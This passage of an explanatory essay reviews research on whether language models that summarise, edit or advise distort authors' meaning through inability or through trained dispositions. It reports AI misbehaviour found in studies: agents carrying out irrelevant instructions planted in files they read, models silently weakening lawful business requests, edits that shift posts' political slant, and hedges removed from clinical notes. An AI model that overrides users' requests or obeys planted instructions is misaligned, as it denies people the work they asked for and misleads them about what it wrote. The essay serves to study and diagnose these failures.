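Peters and Chin-Yee found that most of the newer models in their study overgeneralised more than the older ones. Given a plain request on the medical abstracts, Llama 2 produced 31 additional broad conclusions and Llama 3.3 produced 69. Peters and Chin-Yee propose two causes. Reinforcement learning may have taught models to give the confident, widely applicable answers that raters like, which would be a disposition. Or later training may have disrupted skills learned earlier, which would be a loss of capability.

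The trend was not uniform. ChatGPT-4.5, the newest OpenAI model in the study, added 21 broad conclusions, compared with 45 for ChatGPT-4o, and none of the Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts. All of these companies were making their models more capable, so differences this large between their models suggest that the details of training are responsible. But these models are now well over a year old.

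### Twenty edits in a row

Capability makes a much clearer difference in long editing jobs. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction and crystallography. Each task has an instruction and its reverse, so a model that carried out both perfectly would recover the original document. For example, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back into one file in date order.

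After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, software written for each field compares the result with the original. It ignores harmless changes, such as 200 g of butter becoming 0.2 kg, but penalises 200 g becoming 800 g. GPT-5.4 scored 71.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.9 per cent, so these frontier models corrupted about a quarter of the content on average. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o, released 16 months before GPT-5.4, scored 14.7 per cent.

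We would expect such rapid improvement if the failures came from limited ability. A trained disposition also seems unlikely to explain them, since it is hard to see why a model would favour one amount of butter over another. The pattern of errors is also consistent with limited ability. Most round trips did little damage, and about 80 per cent of the loss came from occasional failures that each lowered the score by at least ten points. Stronger models had fewer of these failures and had them later.

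Some of those failures were probably slips. Others may have come from tasks the model could not do reliably, since splitting, merging and sorting into categories were the hardest operations. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while frontier models mostly kept it but introduced errors, which a user is less likely to notice.

DELEGATE-52 is a deliberately harsh test. A later statement from the same Microsoft research group, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes it as a diagnostic tool and adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work. GPT-5.4 lost less than 6 points after a single round trip, which is closer to what someone editing one essay would experience. More importantly, a model could recover every ingredient in a recipe and still turn a doubtful op-ed into a confident one. More capable models lose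 less content on the benchmark, but they may not be better at preserving stance and certainty.

### Doing more than the user asked

In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's capability poorly predicted whether it kept to the user's request. They adapted 89 command-line tasks by moving a necessary detail from the user's request to a file the agent was likely to read, and adding an irrelevant instruction next to it. In one task, the user wants to recover missing data from a database. The file explains that a log is corrupted, which the agent needs to know, but also tells the reader to save the version number of the operating system's core, which is unrelated to the request.

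The researchers measured two things. Cue utilisation, *U*, is how often the agent completes the task after seeing the necessary detail, counting only tasks it can do when the request is complete. Distraction resistance, *R*, is how often it leaves the irrelevant instruction alone after seeing it. They call the product task alignment:

*T* = *U* × *R*

Across all ten models, the rank correlation between capability and task alignment, calculated from the published figures, is close to zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were about equally capable, solving 73 and 70 per cent of the original tasks. GPT-5.5 had a *U* of 0.85 but an *R* of 0.27, so its task alignment was 23 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7 had a *U* of 0.77 and an *R* of 0.94, which gives 72 per cent. Qwen-3.6-35B solved 31 per cent of the original tasks but reached 37 per cent task alignment, higher than GPT-5.5.

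A general lack of ability can't explain GPT-5.5's score, since it was the best of the ten models at finding and using the necessary detail. But that isn't enough to call this an alignment failure in the sense of overriding the user's request. In the database task, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would ignore the extra instruction because it was "not from the user", while GPT-5.5 wrote that the task "also requires" saving the version number. Taken at face value, this means GPT-5.5 misread what the user's request included rather than setting the request aside.

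Other results from Mavali and colleagues support that reading. The agent MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88 per cent of the irrelevant instructions that had no connection to the task, but only 50 per cent of those written to look relevant. Agents were also more likely to follow an irrelevant instruction when it was next to the useful detail. The agents seem to have been judging whether instructions belonged to the task, but doing so badly.

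A model that rewrites an argument when asked to fix the grammar is also doing more than the user asked. If it has the same problem as GPT-5.5, a more capable version might make the unrequested changes more skilfully. A prompt that states what is outside the task could help more. However, the comparison is limited because a draft rarely contains a stray instruction to change its own conclusion.

### The newest models

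Models in late 2026 still sometimes depart from a request without telling the user. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated or writing a personnel policy. The study tested whether each model wrote what the user asked for, or at least kept any suggested changes separate from the draft. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7 per cent. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, and none exceeded 13.8 per cent.

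The gap was especially wide in some fields. In the more demanding personnel tasks, the two Claude models altered 66.7 per cent of the requests, compared with 5.1 per cent for the other 13 models. If inability were the cause, two frontier models would have to understand instructions about personnel policy far worse than the others, several of which are weaker. It is much more likely that something in their training favours safer or more cautious terms. The Claude models of early 2025 were among the most faithful summarisers of science, and Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at ignoring irrelevant instructions, so a company's models can be unusually faithful in some tasks even if they alter requests unusually often in others.

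AlShikh also challenged the Claude models about 65 of these changes over four turns of conversation. In 75.4 per cent of cases, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement for the user's. If the admissions are accurate, the model understood the instruction and overrode it. But models often agree with a user who complains, and an explanation generated afterwards is not a record of what produced the draft. The admissions would be more convincing if the same models also rejected false accusations about drafts they had written exactly as asked.

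## What the direction of the errors shows

A model's own account of why it changed a text is weak evidence, but researchers can also look at which way the changes go. If a model only loses track of what writers mean, its mistakes should make some essays more favourable to self-driving cars and others less so. If nearly all the mistakes favour the cars, that could mean the model favours them too, but a reader with no preferences can also make one-sided mistakes.

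### Bias and variance

Statisticians separate the two patterns by splitting error into bias and variance. Suppose a draft has a stance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and a model rewrites it four times. Bias is the average stance of the rewrites minus the stance of the draft. Variance is the average squared distance of the rewrites from their own average. Together they make up the average squared error:

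error = bias² + variance

| Editor | Stances of the rewrites | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.5, 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Scattered | 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1 |

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence and calculate it for a set of questions by dividing the total variance by the total error. They had models answer science questions, repair software and respond to safety questionnaires, attempting each item at least 30 times. They found that variance made up more of the error when the models reasoned for longer. They associate failures dominated by bias with misalignment, and those dominated by variance with industrial accidents.

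Error-incoherence is a share of the error, so it can mislead readers about how erratic a model is. In invented examples from *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), a model that is right eight times out of nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125. A model can seem to become less consistent just by being right more often. Graham and colleagues also reanalysed the data on three families of open models and found that the largest model in each family contradicted itself less often than the smallest. This undercuts the earlier finding that larger models are often less consistent.

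Scattered answers can come from a lack of ability, but Graham and colleagues point to two other causes, ambiguity and indifference. An editing model that understood the draft perfectly might still interpret "polish" differently on different attempts, or have no preference between "cool" and "appealing", so its edits would vary.

Consistent errors can come from a lack of ability. Hägele and colleagues trained small models to copy a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As they made the models larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The critical essay *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the smallest models were biased because they could not follow the program, and that nobody would call them misaligned. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample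 error-consistency" as a more precise name.

### Posts that came back more favourable

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured the direction of edits to real Twitter posts on six contested topics. They told nine models to keep the user's "voice and meaning", then asked them to improve each post, polish it or make it more engaging. Each model wrote five versions for each request.

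The researchers scored opinions with five classifiers for each topic, each using a different embedding model. Each classifier compares a post's embedding with the average embeddings of posts in favour and posts against, then outputs its confidence, from 0 to 1, that the post is in favour. The opinion score is a weighted average of the five outputs. This method classified 87 per cent of the human posts correctly.

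The score measures how recognisable the writer's side is, which is not quite the same as how strongly they hold it. A furious but sarcastic post might score close to 0.5. Polishing could therefore change the scores just by making posts clearer, but that should push supporters' scores up and opponents' scores down rather than push both in the same direction.

Tsirtsis and colleagues defined the bias of an edit as the new score minus the old one and fitted a mixed-effects model:

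bias = average shift + effect of the original side + effect of the post + effect of the request + noise

The terms for the post and the request account for repeated measurements, so 15 rewrites of one unusual post don't count as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The main analysis left out rewrites that changed sides because users would be unlikely to publish them.

On average, gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, shifted posts in favour of every topic except atheism. A political preference is unlikely to explain a shift in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, but a habit of writing warmly about whatever a post mentions could explain it.

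The rewrites that changed sides show a more varied pattern. The table shows how often they occurred with gemma-3-12b and with gpt-5.6-luna, a newer OpenAI model. The death penalty figures come from a related task, in which the models turned a one-sentence argument into a post.

| Topic | gemma-3-12b: for → against | gemma-3-12b: against → for | gpt-5.6-luna: for → against | gpt-5.6-luna: against → for |
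|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Some of these reversals are probably scoring errors, since the classifiers correctly classified only 82 per cent of the human posts on feminism. But random errors would not produce such lopsided figures. Warmth towards the topic cannot explain all the reversals either, because both models turned supporters of the death penalty into opponents far more often than opponents into supporters.

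The models' own opinions may also explain the direction of the errors. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked each model to write a statement about each topic and scored the statement in the same way. The correlation between a model's stated opinion and the average shift in its edits was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about a sixth of the variation in the shifts (0.41² ≈ 0.17). Atheism was an exception, because the models wrote favourably about it when asked directly but tended to shift posts against it when editing. For example, gemma-3-12b edited a post that said Jesus "wasn't real" and wrote that his story "continues to inspire and challenge us today".

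### How an impartial reader errs in one direction

Suppose a reader wants only to work out a writer's stance, *s*. The draft gives a noisy reading of it, *z*, which equals *s* plus an error with variance σ². The reader also knows from experience that writers' stances average μ, with variance τ². If both the errors and the stances follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each possible stance proportional to

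exp[−(*z* − *s*)²/2σ² − (*s* − μ)²/2τ²]

This is greatest where (*z* − *s*)/σ² = (*s* − μ)/τ². Solving for *s* gives the reader's best estimate, which is also the average of the stances the reader considers possible:

E[*s*|*z*] = *wz* + (1 − *w*)μ, where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

The estimate is a compromise between what the draft seems to say and what writers usually think. Statisticians call this shrinkage towards the prior, μ. The noise averages out, so the reader's average error for a writer whose true stance is *s* is (1 − *w*)(μ − *s*).

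Let *w* be 0.8 and μ be 0.6:

| True stance | Average estimate | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.28 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.76 | −0.04 |

The reader makes the opponent sound less opposed and the supporter slightly less supportive. If opponents and supporters each write half of the drafts, the average error is +0.02, and a researcher would report a slant in favour. A collection of only opponents' drafts would show a stronger slant, with every average error in the same direction.

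Yet this reader has no preference and is doing as well as anyone could with the evidence. If σ is 0.1, a reader who trusted the draft alone would have an average squared error of 0.01. Shrinkage reduces that to 0.008, averaged across all the writers the reader expects to meet. On the opponent's draft, bias² and variance are both 0.0064, so half of the error would count as bias and, on the usual interpretation, as a sign of misalignment. But this bias is a capability failure, because it arises from the reader's inability to tell exactly what the writer thinks.

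Clearer drafts should also help distinguish shrinkage from a preference for one side. As a draft becomes clearer, *w* approaches 1 and the error from shrinkage disappears. If σ falls from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, the opponent's average error drops from 0.08 to about 0.02. A model that favours one side should keep favouring it however clear the draft is.

### Which errors shrinkage explains

Tsirtsis and colleagues use an equation of the same form to model how an AI system affects opinions on a social network. There, μ is the opinion that the AI "treats as neutral", and it pulls on everyone like an extra neighbour with a fixed opinion. The equation fits whether μ reflects a prediction of what writers think or a preference about what they should say.

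The correlation of 0.41 is also compatible with both shrinkage and preference, because a model learns what people tend to say about feminism and what to say about it when asked from the same training text. The result for atheism fits shrinkage better than preference, because a model could write favourably about atheism while expecting most people who post about religion to be believers. Shrinkage towards a middling prior would also produce the drift towards neutrality in the essays about money.

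Shrinkage explains the size of some changes less well. The estimate always lies between *z* and μ, so it can move from 0.2 to above 0.5 only if *w* is below 0.625, even if the reader expects every writer to be at 1. One post asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 as president. It scored 0.035 for support of Clinton. Qwen3-32B turned it into praise for experience and resilience that scored 0.985, which would require a *w* of less than 0.02, meaning that the reader almost ignored the post. Tsirtsis and colleagues chose this example to illustrate a reversal, so it isn't typical. But gemma-3-12b reversed most of the posts opposing feminism, far more than a competent reader's caution should produce.

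The equation also can't explain polarisation, because a single average can't pull moderate stances towards both extremes. A more complicated prior could still account for these errors, since a reader who expected most people to hold strong views on one side or the other might make them.

### Changing the slant without changing the post

An impartial reader's estimate of what an author means depends on the draft and on what writers generally think, but not on the reader's own politics. Tsirtsis and colleagues gave gemma-3-12b seven versions of its instructions, ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to the liberal equivalent. As the instructions became more conservative, the slant of its edits in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed. More liberal instructions made its edits more favourable to Clinton and less favourable to Trump.

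The posts were the same each time, so differences in reading difficulty can't explain the change. It seems strained to treat an instruction about the model's own views as evidence about its users, though an impartial editor might reason that people who use a conservative assistant are probably conservative and adjust its prior. The experiment shows that a disposition can slant edits in this way, but not that one caused the slant when the instructions contained no politics.

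Tsirtsis and colleagues found a clearer cause for a similar slant in the chatbot Grok. The social network X has a feature in which Grok explains a post, and has published the instructions it gives Grok for this. The researchers gave those instructions to Grok 4.1 Fast with 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Each reply contained three claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled each of the 1,170 claims as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral.

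For pro-choice posts, 35 per cent of the claims supported the post and 10 per cent opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4 per cent opposed it. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one.

They then removed the four guidelines in Grok's instructions one at a time. One guideline was to give "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", while remaining objective. ("Based" is internet slang for being unafraid of giving offence.) Including this guideline added 20 points to the difference, and the slant that remained without it was not statistically significant. Grok could therefore explain the same posts with much less slant, so inability was not the main cause. The task was to add context rather than to rewrite, and the posts dated from 2016, but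 the method would work just as well on an editing tool whose instructions are public.

### Hedges in plain sight

Shrinkage requires uncertain evidence, but a doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" leaves little doubt about how sure they are. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 phrases of this kind and sorted the phrases into five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, unresolved, and merely something to check for. Three models, run at temperature zero, then summarised the documents for other clinicians or rewrote them in plain language for patients. In half of the runs, the prompt also included an instruction to keep hedged statements hedged.

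The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, counting only phrases whose medical subject survived in the new text.

| Task | Told to keep hedges | Level kept | Cue removed, leaving a definite statement | Partly more certain | Less certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | No | 45.6% | 38.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Summary | Yes | 62.5% | 23.6% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Plain-language rewrite | No | 39.0% | 42.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
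| Plain-language rewrite | Yes | 46.1% | 37.0% | 3.9% | 1.5% |

The other two models made similar errors. Over a third of the annotated phrases are firm denials such as "no evidence of". Removing the cue from these would reverse the meaning instead of overstating it, so the fourth column doesn't measure lost hedges alone. Even so, the models made statements more certain far more often than less certain.

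Du and colleagues also asked Gemini about 500 of the phrases, giving it short excerpts and definitions of the levels. It chose the right level 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent expected from guessing. Its mistakes were mostly between neighbouring levels, such as "possible" and "probable". If misreading caused the losses in its summaries, "possible" should often have become "probable" there, but such partial changes were rare. The usual error was to remove the cue entirely. A strong enough prior towards "definite" might explain this, but it should have led Gemini to choose "definite" when questioned as well.

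Du and colleagues conclude that the problem is probably not whether the model recognises uncertainty but "whether it prioritizes preserving uncertainty" over brevity and fluency. Their results are better evidence that the model recognises uncertainty than that it puts brevity and fluency first, because it may have recognised the uncertainty and simply failed to use that information.

Any summary is also likely to lose more hedges than it adds, because shortening a text means removing words, including hedges. A model that favours short sentences will therefore make a text sound more certain even if it has no preference for certainty. Drafts in which certainty takes extra words, such as "this is definitely pneumonia", could test this. A model that just favours brevity should cut "definitely" as readily as "possibly".

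Hospital records provide some independent evidence that the errors lean toward overconfidence. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI-drafted clinical notes with the final versions that clinicians approved. When clinicians replaced text, they added hedges more often than they removed them, in drafts from both systems studied. The clinicians may have wanted more caution than the consultation justified, so their edits don't prove that the drafts were overconfident.

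### Advice that leans towards the model's own side

The best evidence that a model's own position can influence what it writes comes from a study of advice. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. They first made each model choose a side. In new conversations, they then asked it to argue for a given side, to help someone think through a hypothetical question, or to advise a user who faced the decision. In the last two cases, the user said which side they were leaning towards.

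Two other models scored each reply from −4 to +4, and the researchers set the sign so that positive scores favoured the side the model had chosen. For example, a model's reply might score +3 when the user leans towards the model's side and +1 when the user leans the other way. The average of the two scores, 2, measures the influence of the model's own position, and half the difference between them, 1, measures the influence of the user's position.

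When asked to argue for a side, all six models did so almost perfectly. The influence of the request averaged 3.87 out of 4, and the influence of the model's own position was close to zero. But on the hypothetical questions, 46 per cent of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly when the user leaned against the model's chosen side, compared with 16 per cent when the user agreed with the model. Of all the replies that criticised the user's position, 85 per cent did not mention that the model had its own view.

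The users had stated their positions outright, so shrinkage can't explain this difference. A general inability to argue for the other side can't explain it either. But as Graham and colleagues describe, a forced choice may make an indifferent model look opinionated. On public policy, the open model Muse Glimmer took a strong position on 73 per cent of the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 on only 4 per cent, though both avoided a verdict in about 88 per cent of their policy replies.

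For better evidence, Pradhan and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the three open models to predict whether the user's request agreed with the side the model had chosen. Mistral's Ministral followed the user's lean on public policy almost perfectly, so its replies gave little sign of its own choice. The probe still recovered that choice with an accuracy of 0.88, against a baseline of 0.53.

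They then steered the models by pushing their hidden states away from the chosen side. Qwen's average score on the hypothetical questions went from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the opposite side. This steering hardly affected the replies that argued for a requested side. A random push of the same strength did not reverse the replies to the hypothetical questions. These results suggest that the models represent their own position in both situations but use it mainly when advising. Removing the direction from the hidden states instead had no effect, perhaps because the models encode the same information in several ways.

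Arguing for a given side is the closest of these tasks to rewriting an author's essay, and the one in which the models' own positions barely showed. A model can therefore have an opinion without letting it into a text it writes for someone else. However, the researchers asked for the strongest possible argument, which is easier to aim for than the moderate stances that GPT-5.4 often failed to preserve. A request to polish a post also supplies a text without naming the side to take, which may leave more room for the model's own view.

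### Where a preference could come from

Developers have little reason to train a model to remove "possible" from clinical notes, but they may do it by accident. In post-training, raters often compare two answers and pick the better one. If they prefer the crisper of two edited essays, they reward the deletion of "perhaps". Unless they check both versions against the draft, the model isn't penalized for changing the meaning. Rewards for cautious or pleasant answers could similarly teach a model to soften harsh opinions.

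Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between what the model does and what its training rewards, and the gap between what the training rewards and what the developers intended. Suppose an author's stance is 0.2, raters on average reward rewrites at 0.35, and the model's rewrites average 0.4. The total bias is 0.2, of which 0.05 is the model's failure to learn what raters reward and 0.15 comes from the rewards themselves. A more capable model could eliminate the 0.05 but would still have the 0.15. Hägele and colleagues worry that the second gap would dominate the errors of very capable models whose training objectives are poorly specified.

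Many developers now also use models as raters, which could make the problem worse. In Kaliutau's tests, Google's Gemma approved 61 of 77 rewrites that had changed the meaning of a claim, and it still approved 19 of 80 with the checklist. If a judge as lenient as Gemma was without the checklist supplied the rewards, most such changes would go unpenalized, and even a slight preference for crisp prose could determine what the model learns.

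The evidence that models are rewarded for positivity is mixed. *CLEAR* (2025) examined arguments that Llama 3.1 had rewritten to improve them. Sentiment became clearly more negative in 335 texts and clearly more positive in 211, and overall the texts moved towards a neutral tone. A simple reward for positivity should have made more texts positive than negative. These studies may have found shifts in different directions because they used different models and requests. For example, Tsirtsis and colleagues sometimes asked for more engaging posts, which invites enthusiasm.

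Comparing a base model, which has had only pretraining, with its post-trained version would show more directly what the rewards contribute. The available comparisons mostly concern other behaviour. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied why models go along with a user's wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the base model already had the components responsible. Post-training more than doubled the average effect of the ten strongest early components, from 0.051 to 0.116. If editing works similarly, post-training may strengthen a tendency the model learned from its pretraining text.

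Post-training can also weaken a tendency. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared essays by the same two versions of Llama and found that the base model used about 0.5 dashes per 1,000 words, while the post-trained model used none. OpenAI's post-trained model used 14 per 1,000 words. The Llama figures come from only ten essays per version, and dashes rarely affect meaning. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to the style of human writing, but this is also weak evidence about whether a model preserves a particular author's stance.

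*Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica* (2026) found that training a small Microsoft model on about 90,000 examples made its rewrites more faithful to the original's meaning and tone, and slightly less novel. Post-training can therefore teach a model to preserve meaning if the examples reward that. But the model was a weak editor before this training, so some of the gain may have been in its ability to edit.

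None of these studies gave a base model and its post-trained version the same opinionated drafts to edit. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, but researchers could give both models a prompt that shows several drafts with faithful edits and ends with a new draft. If only the post-trained version made posts more favourable to feminism, post-training would be the likely cause. If both did so equally, the slant would probably come from pretraining, but it could be either an expectation about writers or a preference about what to write. Clearer drafts would help distinguish the two, because they should remove the influence of the expectation but not of the preference.

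## When a model can be said to represent a meaning

A model can override an author's meaning only if it represents that meaning, and the direction of its errors can't show that it does. Researchers usually look for such a representation by training a probe on the model's hidden states. A successful probe is fairly easy to build but also easy to overinterpret.

### How to build a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model represents a writer's doubt. They collect 2,000 short drafts for which they know whether the writer was certain, and label each draft *y* = 1 for doubt or *y* = 0 for certainty. They run each draft through the model and save the hidden state *h* of one token at one layer.

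The usual probe is linear. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability of doubt:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *h* + *b*))

Suppose the hidden state had only two numbers, (2, −1), with weights *w* of (1.5, 0.5) and a constant of −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability of doubt would be about 0.82.

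Training finds the weights and constant that minimise the probe's average loss over the *n* training drafts:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)]

The loss is low when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. Training changes only the probe and leaves the language model unchanged.

The researchers then test the probe on new drafts, preferably ones that express doubt in new words. A probe trained on "perhaps" and "maybe" should also detect the doubt in "I wouldn't bet on it". They report the probe's accuracy or its AUC (also written AUROC), which is the chance that it scores a random doubtful draft above a random confident one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

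A probe on the hidden states at the draft's tokens can show what the model has extracted from the draft, but those states are the same whatever request follows. To find out whether the doubt is still present during the edit, researchers have to probe the hidden state at the last token before the new sentence.

### Controls

A probe that scores 90 per cent may have detected doubt or something that tends to accompany it. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels among the drafts and retrain the probe. The new score is what a probe can achieve when the labels are unrelated to the drafts. It may be well above 50 per cent if most of the drafts have the same label.

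Researchers can also shuffle the labels only among sentences in the same position, which preserves any link between position and label but breaks the others. If writers express most of their doubts in their conclusions, for example, a probe could score well just by recognising conclusions, and this control would show how well. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used it on probes that predicted which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would help the model when copied into another run. Earlier states helped more often, so position was informative, but all 50 of the main probes beat the control. Their average lead in AUC was 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B.

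For a word-count baseline, researchers train a second classifier only on how often each word occurs in the draft. If most of the doubtful drafts contain "perhaps", this classifier will do well without using the language model, so the probe is informative only if it outperforms the classifier. Simple clues can be highly predictive. In one task from *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an answer's label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base. For Qwen's answers, the identifier alone was enough for an AUC of 0.9826, so the hidden states could add almost nothing.

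A powerful enough probe could also learn to recognise doubt by itself, even if the model does not represent it, because hidden states preserve much of the text. The probe could do the same from the draft. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe learns by itself. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be a preposition. Nothing in ELMo's training would lead it to encode these labels, so a probe could learn them only by memorising the label for each word.

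Hewitt and Liang subtract the control score from the real one:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on real parts of speech and 71.2 per cent on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A more complex probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. Because the second probe could learn almost any labels, its success on the real task is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

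Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can identify individual words more easily from the first layer. A probe for doubt might similarly do well on an early layer just by detecting the word "perhaps".

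*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on a control task comes from the probe alone. Other tests had suggested its prompt-based probe was highly selective, but the probe scored 74.48 per cent on random parts of speech, less than 20 points below its score on the real ones. If the probe alone were responsible, it should learn the random labels equally well from any hidden states. Low selectivity may therefore partly reflect hidden states in which words are easy to tell apart. Testing on new wordings avoids much of this problem, because no probe can memorise a phrase it has never seen.

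### Decodable, used and believed

If a probe passes these controls, information about the writer's doubt is decodable, meaning that a simple classifier can recover it from the hidden states. This is a modest claim, because the hidden states carry forward the draft that contains this information, and it would be surprising if they held no trace of it.

A stronger claim is that the model uses the information, so that its output would change if the information did. An even stronger claim is that the model believes the writer is unsure. A belief here is a representation that works as beliefs do in people, in that it is mostly accurate, fits with the model's other beliefs and guides what the model writes. A model can believe that a writer has doubts about self-driving cars without sharing those doubts, and it needs only the belief about the writer to edit faithfully.

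If a model deletes an author's "perhaps", researchers need to show more than that the doubt can be decoded from the model's internal states before calling the deletion an alignment failure, because encoding the doubt without using it is a capability failure. They may not need to show that the model has beliefs, since it could keep track of hedges while editing without having a general way of representing which claims are true.

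### Harding's criteria

Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) proposes three criteria for saying that part of a model represents a property, and a test for each. The hidden states must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the states to misrepresent the property.

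The test for information is a successful probe. Let *Z* be whether the writer is in doubt. The information that the hidden states carry about *Z* is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* before looking at the hidden state and *H*(*Z*|*h*) is what remains afterwards. The probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty, so a low loss guarantees a minimum amount of information. If half the drafts express doubt, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The hidden states must then carry at least 0.85 bits about the writer's doubt.

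To test whether a model uses information about doubt, researchers reduce that information in the hidden state while leaving everything else the state encodes unchanged. If the output gets worse, the model was using the information. For example, a model that normally keeps "perhaps" when editing should start to drop it.

Both parts of that intervention are hard. The model may extract doubt from the hidden state differently from the probe, so Harding requires the change to work against every successful probe that could plausibly stand in for the rest of the model. In practice, researchers can only train several probes and check them all. The change might also disrupt the model's processing of the sentence's grammar, and that disruption could itself make "perhaps" disappear. Researchers can check for this with probes for grammar, topic and stance, and by comparing the change's effect with that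 of a random change of the same size.

Harding counts information as used only if the output gets worse without it. This test needs adjusting for an editor that recognises doubt in order to delete it. If the doubt were harder to detect, such an editor might leave "perhaps" in place, making the rewrite more faithful. The editor would then fail the test if output were judged by faithfulness, even though it had been relying on the information. Researchers studying overrides should therefore look for any systematic change in how the model treats hedges, including an improvement.

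Harding illustrates misrepresentation with BERT, an early language model from Google. Suppose BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Correcting the hidden state so that probes identify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The same correction could help diagnose a lost hedge. If the hidden states encode "Perhaps America is not ready" as a confident claim, and correcting them restores "perhaps" to the output, the model had misread the writer, which is a capability failure. If the states already encode the doubt correctly, the cause must lie later in the computation.

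Sometimes there may be no definite answer about what the hidden states represent. Writers use "perhaps" both to be polite and to express doubt. If politeness and doubt always occurred together in the drafts, researchers might be unable to change one in the hidden states without changing the other. Harding accepts that it can then be indeterminate which of the two a model represents. Researchers can reduce this problem by including sentences such as "Perhaps you could close the door", which is polite but hardly doubtful.

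*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, which makes claims about representation less general. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion, partly because a mostly inaccurate representation can still help a model succeed at a narrow task. These objections are reasonable for a general theory of representation, but task-specific criteria are an advantage for diagnosing an edit, because a model may use the writer's doubt when someone asks about it but not when polishing the essay. GPT-4o, similarly, could explain a rhyme scheme that it failed to follow.

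### When a representation counts as a belief

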